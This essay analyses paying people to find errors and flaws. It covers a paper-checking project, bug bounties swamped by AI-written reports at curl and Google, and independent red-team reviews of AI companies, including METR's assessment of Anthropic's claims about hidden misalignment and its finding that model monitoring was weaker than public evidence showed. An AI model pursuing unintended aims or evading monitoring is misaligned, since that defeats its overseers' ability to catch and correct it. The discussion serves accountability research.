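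Low pay is an obvious possible reason why checkers are hard to recruit. Wessel suggested that a postdoctoral researcher earning $58,000 a year might well look for a bug in a neuroscience paper for $1,000. That salary is about $28 an hour, so $1,000 would cover 36 hours. If getting the code to run and working through the analysis took two full weeks, the $1,000 fee would amount to $12.50 an hour, and the minimum fee would amount to less than $4 an hour. A one-in-four chance of the top bonus would add 625 francs on average, but the checker can't count on receiving it.

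ERROR could have paid checkers more by checking fewer papers. With 30 papers instead of 100, it could have spent about 8,300 francs on each. After the payment to authors, this would have left nearly 100 francs an hour for two weeks' work. The plan to cover 100 papers kept the fee low, and the project then fell far short of that number.

But better pay might not have been enough, because the Red Team Challenge paid little and still had more volunteers than places. Its organisers had only one manuscript to check and could use people with fairly general skills. ERROR has to find a suitable checker for each paper, and many of the people who understand a specialised paper best will also know its authors. Suppose 40 people know both the topic and the statistical methods well enough to check a particular paper. If a third of them have worked with or compete with the authors, and one in ten of the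 rest would accept an invitation, only two or three possible checkers remain.

Training can enlarge the pool of checkers, though slowly. ERROR's Ian Hussey began teaching a master's course at Bern on finding errors in 2023, and King's College London ran a similar course at a summer school in 2024. AI may help sooner. Rege argues that a careful non-specialist with a good AI assistant can now check claims that once needed an expert, and can do it in days instead of months. If so, the skills shortage would ease and checkers on a fixed fee would earn more per hour.

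Payment would do less about the fear of offending someone. Suppose a young researcher thinks there is a 2% chance that a critical report will cost her a job worth 50,000 francs to her. Her expected loss is 1,000 francs, which equals ERROR's highest basic fee. The bonus only partly makes up for this, because the errors that earn the most are also the most likely to make an enemy. The consent rule helps because authors who invite a review are less likely to resent it, but other researchers whose work builds on the paper have not agreed to the review.

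Elson also needs people to put aside work that counts towards their careers. A professor like Poldrack can treat a review as an interesting diversion. He told The Transmitter that it was more fun than ordinary peer review because he only had to check whether the work was correct. Someone on a two-year contract has to take the same two weeks from work on her own paper. Hiring committees will read that paper but may never hear of the review.

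### What draws people to bug hunting

Software bounties recruit from a different population. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, asked 56 bug hunters to list what mattered to them, had 159 rate the answers and interviewed 24. From the ratings they estimated a "worth" π for each benefit of bug hunting, such that the probability of a hunter ranking benefit j above benefit k is

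π(j) / (π(j) + π(k)).

Money ranked first among hunters' motives, with a worth of 0.191, followed by learning at 0.170 and enjoyment at 0.140. The chance that a hunter puts money above learning is therefore 0.191 / (0.191 + 0.170), or 53%. The chance that a hunter puts money above altruism, which has a worth of 0.062, is about 75%. Reputation ranked near the bottom, which surprised Akgul and colleagues because earlier research had treated it as a major motive.

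The survey covered people who already hunt bugs and could not reach many who had tried and given up. Money presumably matters to these bug hunters, but most scientists who could check a paper already have a salary and instead lack time and job security. The chance to learn probably motivates both groups. A bug hunter can use a new technique on the next target and study published reports to see how others found flaws. Doctoral students could learn from ERROR's reports in the same way, particularly if the reports explain how the checker found each error.

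Letting checkers choose their papers may matter more than ERROR's design allows for. When bug hunters choose a programme, they care most about its scope, meaning which products they may search (a worth of 0.156, against 0.120 for the reward). They prefer targets they know, where they have a good chance of finding something. ERROR instead invites each checker to examine one paper that somebody else has chosen. Scientists check papers without pay when the subject annoys or interests them. In December 2025 ERROR recommended a blogger's critique of a study claiming that multilingualism protects against accelerated ageing. ERROR could cheaply try publishing a list of papers whose authors have agreed and letting qualified people pick from it.

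The hunters complained most about sponsors who answer slowly or not at all, and next about rewards that were lower than they expected. ERROR has an advantage here because it handles the correspondence and guarantees a fee. A checker who disagrees with its judgment of an error's severity loses only part of the payment.

### Paying peer reviewers

Journals have tested payment on a larger scale than ERROR, for the easier task of ordinary peer review. From September 2023 to March 2024, *Critical Care Medicine* alternated every two weeks between offering reviewers $250 and offering nothing. It invited 715 people, and 53% of those offered money accepted, compared with 48% of the others, according to Slashdot's *Publishers Trial Paying Peer Reviewers*. The paid reviews arrived a day sooner on average. *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (2025) calls the rise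 in completed reviews modest. Editors assessed 205 of the 333 reports and saw no difference in quality.

If everyone who accepts also delivers a review, each additional review would cost the journal $2,650. For every 100 invitations, it would pay 53 people $250 each, a total of $13,250, to get 5 more reviews than it would have had for free. Google had the same problem when it raised its bounties. ERROR has it to a lesser degree, because hardly anyone was doing systematic error checks for free.

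*Biology Open* paid $284 a review and got reviews back in 4.6 working days, compared with 38 days for unpaid ones. The other journal paid nearly the same but saved only a day, so the size of the fee can't explain the difference. How a journal recruits and organises its paid reviewers may matter more than how much it pays them.

The trial at *Critical Care Medicine* showed no sign of what economists call crowding out, a common worry about paying for scholarly work. Crowding out happens when a payment weakens the motives people already had, for instance by making a favour to colleagues feel like a badly paid job. Neither acceptance of review invitations nor the quality of reviews fell. The reviewers interviewed for *Motivations and barriers to engaging in peer review* talked mostly about satisfaction and service to science, though one said that vouchers "are not the main reason" but do help.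 On this evidence, small payments do no visible harm and not much good. *The present and future of peer review* also argues that token payments don't meaningfully change whether people accept reviews or how carefully they do them.

None of this evidence covers a bonus that rises with the damage to a colleague's paper. A flat fee for reviewing looks like pay for work, but some researchers might see a bonus for a retraction as a bounty on a person. ERROR could test how the bonus affects recruitment by offering some checkers its present terms and others a higher flat fee with no bonus. The Unjournal, which pays for evaluations of research and publishes them, was aiming for an average of $450 per evaluator in 2025, according to a comment on *The ERROR project*.

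### Offering a publication as well

ERROR plans to add publication in a journal to address the career problem. Checkers' reports already appear online as preprints, but a young researcher can list a journal article among her publications. Journals for such work have begun to appear. Replication Research, hosted by the University of Münster, publishes attempts to reproduce earlier results and is free for authors and readers, according to its launch notice, *New Journal*.

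How much this credit helps a checker depends on hiring committees. *When peer review drags on*, written from the perspective of early-career researchers, considers formal recognition of reviewing as scholarly output one of the most promising ways to recruit more reviewers. A new journal has little standing at first, and a committee that ignores reviews may also ignore short articles about errors in other people's papers. Several members of the Red Team Challenge similarly doubted the value of being named as authors.

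Publication also makes the checker easier to identify. *When peer review drags on* notes that signing a critique can feel risky for a junior reviewer assessing senior colleagues. Doctoral students who need another short article have the most to fear from signing it, and tenured professors, who can sign safely, have little use for one. ERROR could let checkers stay anonymous when the report comes out and claim the article later, once they have a secure job. Checkers who need the credit for their next application would still have to risk signing, and a higher fee may be a better offer for them.

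## Sorting valid reports from invalid ones

Someone has to read every report before the sponsor can pay for any of them. Security teams call this first sorting into valid, invalid and duplicate reports triage. If triage costs t per report and a share v of the reports is valid, each valid flaw costs the sponsor

t/v + reward.

Suppose t, the cost of sorting one report, is $300. If 15% of reports are valid, the sponsor spends $2,000 on sorting for each valid one, so a flaw with a $1,000 reward costs $3,000 in total. If only 5% are valid, sorting costs $6,000 per valid report and the total rises to $7,000.

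For a company, $300 is a plausible figure. Pesoli and colleagues assume that an expert needs between half an hour and two hours to check a report, at $100 to $250 an hour, or $50 to $500 per report. As a benchmark for v, they cite a two-week search of Firefox in which Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 and sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities, just under 20%, so even a well-equipped team may send about five reports for each one accepted.

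### Why people send weak reports

Suppose a checker thinks a suspected flaw has a chance q of being real. She can expect to make money by reporting it if q × B is greater than w, where B is the reward and w is the cost of writing the report. If the reward is $500 and a convincing report takes a day's work worth $400, she needs to be more than 80% sure. If an AI tool writes the report for $1, she needs to be only 0.2% sure to break even. If every report had just a 0.2% chance of being valid, the sponsor would sort through an average of 500 reports for each valid flaw, which would cost $150,000 at $300 a report.

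She could check her suspicion first. Suppose this would cost her $150 and settle the matter, and that 85% of her suspicions are false. Checking would save the sponsor an average of 0.85 × $300, or $255, but would save her only 85 cents in writing costs. If she would otherwise send the report, and h is the cost of checking, she has a reason to check only when

h < (1 − q) × w,

although checking is worthwhile for the two sides together whenever

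h < (1 − q) × (w + t).

Sponsors have always had to assess the reports they receive, so a report can be worth submitting for the checker but not worth assessing for the sponsor. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, attribute invalid reports partly to misaligned incentives between checkers and organisations, and use a theoretical model to evaluate ways of reducing them. When reports were slow to write, checkers had some reason to be careful about what they submitted, but AI has removed most of that reason by making reports quick to write.

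Many people who send bad reports mean no harm. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the free software project curl, told a conference in February 2026 that people ask ChatGPT to find a security problem and believe it when it produces one (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

### The end of curl's bounty

curl transfers data over the internet, and phones, cars and televisions all contain it. There are perhaps 30 billion installations, according to Stenberg, in *The pressure*. No company owns the project, and a small team handles its security reports.

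curl launched its bounty with HackerOne in April 2019. Rewards ran from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, and for many years the Internet Bug Bounty paid them. By the time it closed, the programme had produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000, or roughly $1,150 each. Stenberg considers it a success that made curl better.

Sorting reports was never free. By around the start of 2024, curl had received 415 reports. Of these, 64 were vulnerabilities, 77 were mostly ordinary bugs, and the other 66% were neither. If sorting cost $300 a report, the total would have been $124,500, compared with about $70,000 paid in rewards. The real cost was probably lower, because Stenberg could usually recognise a bad report at a glance then.

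AI made sorting reports harder. In December 2023 someone with a decent reputation on HackerOne sent curl a neat report of a memory error, with a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times, asked where the error was, and concluded that there wasn't one only after several confused answers. In May 2025 another report described an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a recent web protocol. It named a function that did not exist and included fake output from a debugging tool. Stenberg told the conference that he had wasted far too much time on that report.

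In earlier years, somewhat more than 15% of the reports curl received identified real vulnerabilities. Stenberg says the share began to fall in the second half of 2024. In 2025 it was below 5%, so more than three times as many reports had to be sorted to find each valid flaw.

Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*, wrote that curl had received seven reports within 16 hours. Some described real bugs, but none was a vulnerability. By then curl had received 20 reports that year. It ended the bounty on 31 January, explaining in a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

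It is hard to tell how much of the trouble came from the money. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Reports to curl had risen sharply over the past year, while reports to the others had stayed flat or fallen slightly, so a reward alone was not enough to cause a flood. Reports can also surge without a reward. A member of Stenberg's audience said that they were up 600% at a project that had never had a bounty. Reporters can still hope for public credit, and a small chance of it may be enough when a report takes almost no effort to write.

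The weeks after the closure didn't settle the question. On 4 February Stenberg said early figures suggested the closure might not make much difference. Later that month he wrote that the number of reports had fallen substantially. But curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, so some senders may not have found where to submit reports.

### Good reports, but too many of them

curl went back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying rewards, because GitHub's reporting system lacked features it needed. The bad reports did not come back. By April, Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, could write that between 15% and 16% of reports were identifying vulnerabilities again, and that many more of the rest described real bugs. Almost every reporter now seemed to be using AI, and using it well. When a reader asked what curl had done, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, answered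 that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

Reports were also arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had noticed the same trend. By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, and he was spending almost all his working time on them.

A valid report takes much longer to deal with than an invalid one. After confirming the flaw, the team has to judge how serious it is, work out which versions it affects, write a fix and publish an advisory, while keeping in touch with the person who reported it. Suppose sorting a report takes 2 hours and dealing with a valid flaw takes another 20. The table compares a month at roughly the 2025 rate with one at roughly the spring 2026 rate.

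| | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a month | 15 | 30 |
| Share valid | 5% | 15% |
| Hours spent sorting | 30 | 60 |
| Hours spent on valid flaws | 15 | 90 |
| Total hours | 45 | 150 |
| Hours per valid flaw | 60 | 33 |

Each valid flaw took curl about half as much work as before, which is an improvement by the measure at the start of this section, but the total work more than tripled and the team hadn't grown. A bounty sponsor that budgets for rewards but not for repairs can end up in the same position.

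In October curl fixed 22 vulnerabilities in a single release, which Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). By November 2026 it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, almost as many as the bounty had produced in nearly seven years. By then curl clearly no longer needed to pay people to look for flaws, but this doesn't show that the rewards had been useless, because the tools had improved so much in the meantime.

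Since 26 October the curl project has asked people to report minor flaws openly on GitHub, where anyone can help to assess and repair them. Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* explains how outsiders can join in. The team could quickly rate more than 90% of recent submissions below "high" severity, so most of the work can now happen in public. curl accepts the risk that attackers may read about a minor flaw before users have the repair, but it still handles serious flaws privately.

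The team had already tried a blunter measure, refusing all vulnerability reports throughout July except those from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while, because the maintainers rested and got back to work they enjoyed. He knew of no resulting attacks but admitted it was too early to be sure. On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic reported a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. If she had found it in early July, her report would have had to wait about a month.

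### Two pauses for different reasons

Google paused its open-source bounty on 1 October 2026 because of invalid automated reports. The bounty began in August 2022 and covered software such as the programming language Go. Rewards ranged from $100 to $31,337, according to Poireault (2026) in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*.

The pause is narrower than some headlines suggest. Google will still process earlier reports and accept new ones about its supply chain, the systems it uses to build and distribute the software. Its cloud bounty may accept some of the other reports. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, adds that Google is meanwhile directing people to its other bounties and to a programme that pays for security improvements.

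The Internet Bug Bounty had paused on 27 March for a different reason: discoveries were outpacing repairs. According to its notice, the fund had always put 80% of its rewards toward finding flaws and 20% toward repairing them. The pause also halted Node.js's bounty, which had been running since 2016, according to the project's *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. If curl had kept its bounty open for another two months, it would have lost its main source of reward money too.

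Google had too many invalid reports, while the Internet Bug Bounty was worried about too many valid ones. A sponsor should find out which problem it has before choosing a remedy. Better filtering would help Google, but even a perfect filter would not help a maintainer repair 20 genuine flaws.

### Keeping weak reports out

The curl project first added a question to its report form about whether the reporter had used AI. People answered honestly for three or four reports, then stopped admitting it. Stenberg banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. He also ridiculed them in public, which helped a little. One of them told him that he had ruined their professional life. Stenberg thought this was exaggerated, since he knew the person only by an alias, but he conceded that they might be a teenager who had made one mistake.

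Admitting only invited checkers is more effective. GitHub now reserves its best rewards for people who have already found flaws in its products, which gives them a reason to protect their standing. But Stenberg says most reports to a project like curl come from people who have never sent it one before. An invitation-only programme would turn away almost all of them, including some who found a serious flaw by accident.

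Reputation scores are less strict because a checker can build a record elsewhere. Node.js has introduced a minimum score on Signal, HackerOne's reputation measure. A minimum stops people from escaping a ban with a new account, but it also excludes honest beginners. Reporters with good scores can still send invalid reports, as happened with the nonexistent memory error reported to curl. HackerOne lowers a reporter's reputation after a rejection, but Stenberg found that a single rejection had little effect.

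A refundable deposit would make the checker share the cost of a bad report. If writing costs nothing, a deposit of d deters anyone whose chance of being right is q when

d > q × B / (1 − q).

To deter reports with a 5% chance of being valid, curl would have needed a deposit of about $26 for a $500 reward and $526 for the $10,000 reward for a critical flaw. A flat $10 fee would have stopped hardly anyone from claiming to have found a critical flaw. A checker who was 90% sure of one could easily accept the $526 deposit, since on average she would lose $53 of it and gain $9,000.

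A deposit can also give people a reason to check their own work. If the checker with the $150 test stood to lose $300, she would save an average of $255 by running the test first, so she would run it. Setting the deposit equal to t aligns her interests with the sponsor's.

Stenberg has rejected requiring deposits for curl, at least for now. Taking payments from many countries and handling refunds would create more work, and a fee would keep out some people who have found real flaws. A student in a poor country may not have $526, however sure she is of her finding. A sponsor that kept the deposits would also profit from rejecting reports, so a third party should hold the money.

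### Demanding proof and automating the sorting

A sponsor can instead ask for a working demonstration. Stenberg advises reporters to include a program that triggers the flaw and, if possible, a proposed repair. Paganini reported that Google now wants Chrome reports to contain little more than a demonstration and the files needed to confirm it. This saves engineers time because they have less to read and don't have to reconstruct the problem themselves.

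However, a demonstration can prove that a bug exists without proving that it matters. In November 2026 Anthropic sent curl the results of a free automated scan that it runs for open-source projects. They included 45 supposed vulnerabilities, each with a program to reproduce it. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
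| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The proposed fix for the last of these would have created the vulnerability it was meant to remove. The scanner was correct that something needed fixing about 91% of the time, but it greatly overstated how serious the problems were. curl had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a minor vulnerability, so it might have accepted a few more of the reports a year earlier.

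Google's experience suggests that asking for proof isn't enough. In March it began requiring stronger evidence for its open-source bounty, such as a reproduction of the flaw in its automated testing service, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). It paused the programme about six months later anyway, possibly because somebody still had to open each report to check whether the proof was there and worked.

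Software can do some of this sorting. When someone proposes a change to curl's code, about 200 automated checks run before a maintainer needs to look at it, and Stenberg says AI-written changes have caused curl far less trouble than AI-written reports. A sponsor could similarly run each report's demonstration on an isolated computer and return the report if the demonstration fails.

Suppose an automated filter removes 80% of invalid reports but also 10% of valid ones. Out of 100 reports, 5 of them valid, it would leave 19 invalid reports and an average of 4.5 valid ones. Sorting these would cost $7,050, or about $1,570 per valid flaw, compared with $6,000 without the filter. The sponsor would save $22,950 but miss half a valid flaw on average, so the filter would be worth using unless a missed flaw costs more than about $46,000. A missed flaw could cost a browser maker more than that, so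 the company could read a random sample of the rejected reports to estimate how often the filter rejects valid ones.

Developers need examples of rejected reports to build such a filter. *From Reviewers' Lens*, a 2025 study that used language models to examine why reports fail, drew all its data from reports disclosed publicly on HackerOne. Most sponsors have little reason to publish their rejections, but curl does so as policy, which also lets new reporters see what has failed before.

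### Paying for repairs

These measures don't give maintainers more time to repair genuine flaws. A sponsor can move some of its money from finding flaws to fixing them, as Google is doing in a small way by sending people to its programme for security improvements. The Internet Bug Bounty's split of 80% for finding a flaw and 20% for fixing it made sense when finding was the hard part. If a flaw earns $1,000 in total and takes ten hours to repair, the 20% share pays $20 an hour, while an even split would pay $50.

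Paying outsiders for repairs helps only up to a point, because a maintainer has to review their work. Some of the repairs that came with Anthropic's scan were almost exactly right, but more often the team had to work through a long report and write its own repair. When Stenberg described the results, 11 of the bugs were still unresolved. He values even imperfect repairs because they help maintainers understand the problem and save some of the work.

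Paying the maintainers would address the shortage more directly. Stenberg wants companies that rely on curl to buy support contracts so that the project can hire more developers. Only customers could get a security problem dealt with during the July break, which gave companies an extra reason to buy a contract, but no new customers signed up.

A project can also decide to treat fewer flaws as vulnerabilities. This saves work for others too, since security teams around the world have to update their copies of curl each time it announces a vulnerability. Stenberg now rejects more reports of problems that arise only from combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. The project still fixes many of them as ordinary bugs, without an advisory or an urgent update.

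### When AI tools flag errors in papers

An AI tool can look for errors in a research paper much as it looks for bugs in code, and the cost of sorting its reports can be calculated the same way. As a human baseline, the Red Team Challenge received 107 reports that yielded 18 critical issues, five of them major. That is 17% for critical issues, close to curl's rate in a good year, but less than 5% for major ones. At the same 45 minutes a report and $40 an hour, sorting cost $30 a report, or about $180 for each critical issue and $640 for each major one.

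Suppose a funder runs an AI tool on 1,000 papers and gets ten flags per paper. Sorting all 10,000 flags at the same rate would take 7,500 hours, about four years of full-time work, and cost $300,000. If the tool were as accurate on papers as Anthropic's scanner was on curl, 9,100 flags would point to something that needed correcting, at a sorting cost of $33 each. But only about 1,100 would be as serious as the tool had rated them, at $270 each. Whether the tool was worth using would depend on whether the funder wanted to correct the record or find studies whose conclusions are wrong.

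Reports of flaws in papers may well be harder to sort than reports of flaws in code. Anyone can recalculate a percentage in a few minutes, so a tool that flags wrong percentages can be useful even if it is often mistaken. If checking a flag costs $5 and only 20% of flags are right, each real error costs $25 to find. A claim that an experiment doesn't support its conclusion may take a specialist half a day to check. At $200 a flag and the same 20%, each real error costs $1,000 to find, and the authors may still disagree, with no program to run that would settle the question.

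An open bounty on papers would be especially exposed to invalid reports. In Rege's proposed scheme for machine learning papers, rewards start at about $5,000 and three senior researchers judge each claim. If each judge spent two hours on a claim at $100 an hour, judging it would cost $600. If 5% of claims were valid, judging would cost $12,000 per valid claim, more than twice the smallest reward. Anyone with an AI tool could submit claims about all 100 papers in an afternoon.

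ERROR avoids this problem because it commissions one checker for each paper and guarantees a fee, so nobody gains by sending it hundreds of guesses. A funder that wants to use AI could have a hired checker run the tool and sort its flags. Checking ten flags at 45 minutes each would take less than a tenth of a two-week review. The authors would then hear only about errors that a person had confirmed.

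Before using a tool on thousands of papers, a funder should measure its accuracy on a random sample of its flags. If two specialists each judged the same 100 flags, at $30 per flag for each specialist, the check would cost about $6,000. If 40 of the flags were correct, the tool's true rate of correct flags would probably be between 30% and 50%, which is precise enough to decide whether sorting the rest is worth the money.

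## Keeping the sponsor and the checkers honest

A sponsor can save money by ruling that a real flaw is minor or out of scope. At GitHub's public rates, rating a high-severity flaw as medium would save $3,000. If the arbiter works for the sponsor, the checker may have nobody independent to appeal to.

A sponsor with a reputation to protect may care more about the result than about the reward it has to pay. An AI company that wants to call its model safe can define the claim so narrowly that almost nothing would refute it. It can also make checkers sign away the right to discuss what they find, or rehire only the teams that found little.

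Outsiders can rarely tell whether any of this is happening. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reports that OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded only six flaws, and that its average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The post's preferred explanation is that OpenAI's products were already fairly robust, but few people may have been looking, or OpenAI may have been interpreting its rules strictly to save money.

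Checkers may also be tempted to exaggerate a flaw if severe ones earn a bonus, or to hold it back until the reward rises. Suppose someone had found a universal jailbreak in June 2026 and expected OpenAI to double its reward the next month, as it did. She would have gained on average by waiting if there was less than a 50% chance that either a rival would report first or OpenAI would block her method.

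A hired team that wants the sponsor to hire it again has less to gain from exaggerating flaws. Suppose a red team earns $200,000 a year from one AI company, and an honest but harsh report would cut its chance of another year's contract from 90% to 50%. Honesty then costs the team 0.4 × $200,000, or $80,000, on average. If somebody rechecks one report in five and always catches a false one, the penalty for a false report has to exceed $80,000 / 0.2, or $400,000, to keep the team honest. If the company has no say in who gets the next contract, honesty costs the team nothing and a small penalty is enough.

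### Factory audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that changing these incentives works comes from industrial pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, in western India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Highly polluting factories there had to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its wastewater and air.

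Before the experiment began, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audit system produced unreliable information, even though its rules looked strict. An audit firm could work for the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

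The experiment covered all 473 factories that were subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and changed the terms for the other 233:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
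- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of factories under the old system and found that 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because a very clean result would have looked suspicious. The new terms cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

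In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that it reported more truthfully when the factory was not its client, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

The factories in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's. If readings follow a bell curve, that is like moving a factory from the 50th percentile of pollution to about the 42nd. The dirtiest factories cut their pollution most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

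The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They found some evidence, from outside the randomised comparison, that paying for accuracy helped in its own right. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. A factory could still bribe its assigned auditor if nobody rechecked the work. If rechecks were the only change, factories would go on choosing their auditors, who would still profit from a reputation for leniency.

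### From factories to AI models

To copy the Gujarat scheme, AI developers could pay into a common fund. An independent body would pick a red team for each model and pay it a flat fee, and a second team would repeat a random fifth of the tests. This would probably cost developers more than hiring the cheapest willing team. In Gujarat the new fee was almost twice the old price, not counting the cost of rechecking.

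AI safety testing has far fewer teams to choose from, though. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names three organisations the company was working with: SecureBio, Accenture and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. A random draw from such a short list could easily send a biology specialist to test for software sabotage. But even a draw between two suitable teams would weaken the evaluators' incentive to be lenient, provided the developer couldn't reject the team drawn.

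Rechecking also requires an agreed way to measure. In Gujarat the colleges tested for the same pollutants in the same places with the same methods. A second red team could repeat a fixed list of biosafety questions, but rechecking a judgement that a model has no hidden aims would be harder. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Two teams could therefore reach different answers even if both were honest.

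Gujarat's regulator could also close a factory or cut off its electricity, so a truthful report could have consequences. A developer that hires a red team voluntarily can usually read a bad report and carry on. Better terms would still give the public a more accurate report, but there is less reason to expect the developer to change its behaviour as the factories did.

### Terms for a red-team contract

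A sponsor can write some of this independence into the contract even without a common fund. The table compares weak and strong versions of the most important terms.

| Term | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The sponsor selects documents for the team | The team chooses what to inspect and can run its own tests |
| Hours | The work ends on the product's launch date | The fee covers a set number of hours, with more if the team finds something serious |
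| Payment | The sponsor pays and can hold back the last instalment | A separate fund pays the full fee whatever the result |
| Judgement | The sponsor's staff decide how serious a flaw is | An arbiter accepted by both sides decides |
| Publication | The sponsor can veto the report | The team can publish after a fixed period |
| Withholding | The sponsor can remove anything without saying so | The sponsor can remove only agreed kinds of information, and the team marks each cut |

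A strong contract term can't always make up for a weak one. A team with full access but no right to publish can warn only the sponsor, and a team that can publish freely may give the public false confidence if it sees only selected documents.

METR dealt with some of these problems in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of several AI companies. The companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, but until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could drop out without the public knowing. If four of ten participating companies had a serious problem and three of those four dropped out, the report would show a problem at one company in seven, or 14%, when the true figure was 40%. METR acknowledged that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Publishing the list of participants at the start would prevent companies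 from dropping out unnoticed.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) devotes more than 60 pages to the danger that the company's models might pursue aims it did not intend. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. METR's task was to assess whether this argument justified Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was low.

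METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. METR worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and calls its review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. METR made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

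Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The models are quickly becoming more capable, so their limitations will offer less reassurance over time. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

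Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could warn readers of the public version about this, but those readers had to take METR's word for how much the missing examples mattered.

METR has said that AI companies did not pay it for earlier evaluations, though they gave it free access to models and computing credits. The October review was presumably unpaid too. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it has little need of a fee from Anthropic. That removes one of the pressures that Gujarat's auditors faced, provided METR's donors don't have large stakes in AI companies.

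A checker can be tied to its sponsor socially as well as financially. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic for that role, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it had. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

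METR's record is some evidence that it is willing to criticise Anthropic. METR staff had already written, in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. But METR needs access to do its work, and Anthropic decides whether to grant it. Even after publishing several critical reviews, METR might hesitate to publish one that could end a friendly relationship with Anthropic.

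### More access, less public evidence

Anthropic improved the terms in October 2026. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR employees now work in the company's offices with access comparable to that of its own staff, and that Anthropic can't veto their findings. Anthropic also said that independent evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. But it can still require METR to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

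That exception had a clear effect within weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could tell readers that evidence had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it. It also listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

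On the same day, METR published a second review of Anthropic's August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold Anthropic had set. METR had access to confidential data, so it could question Anthropic's interpretation of the evidence, though outsiders could see only part of that evidence.

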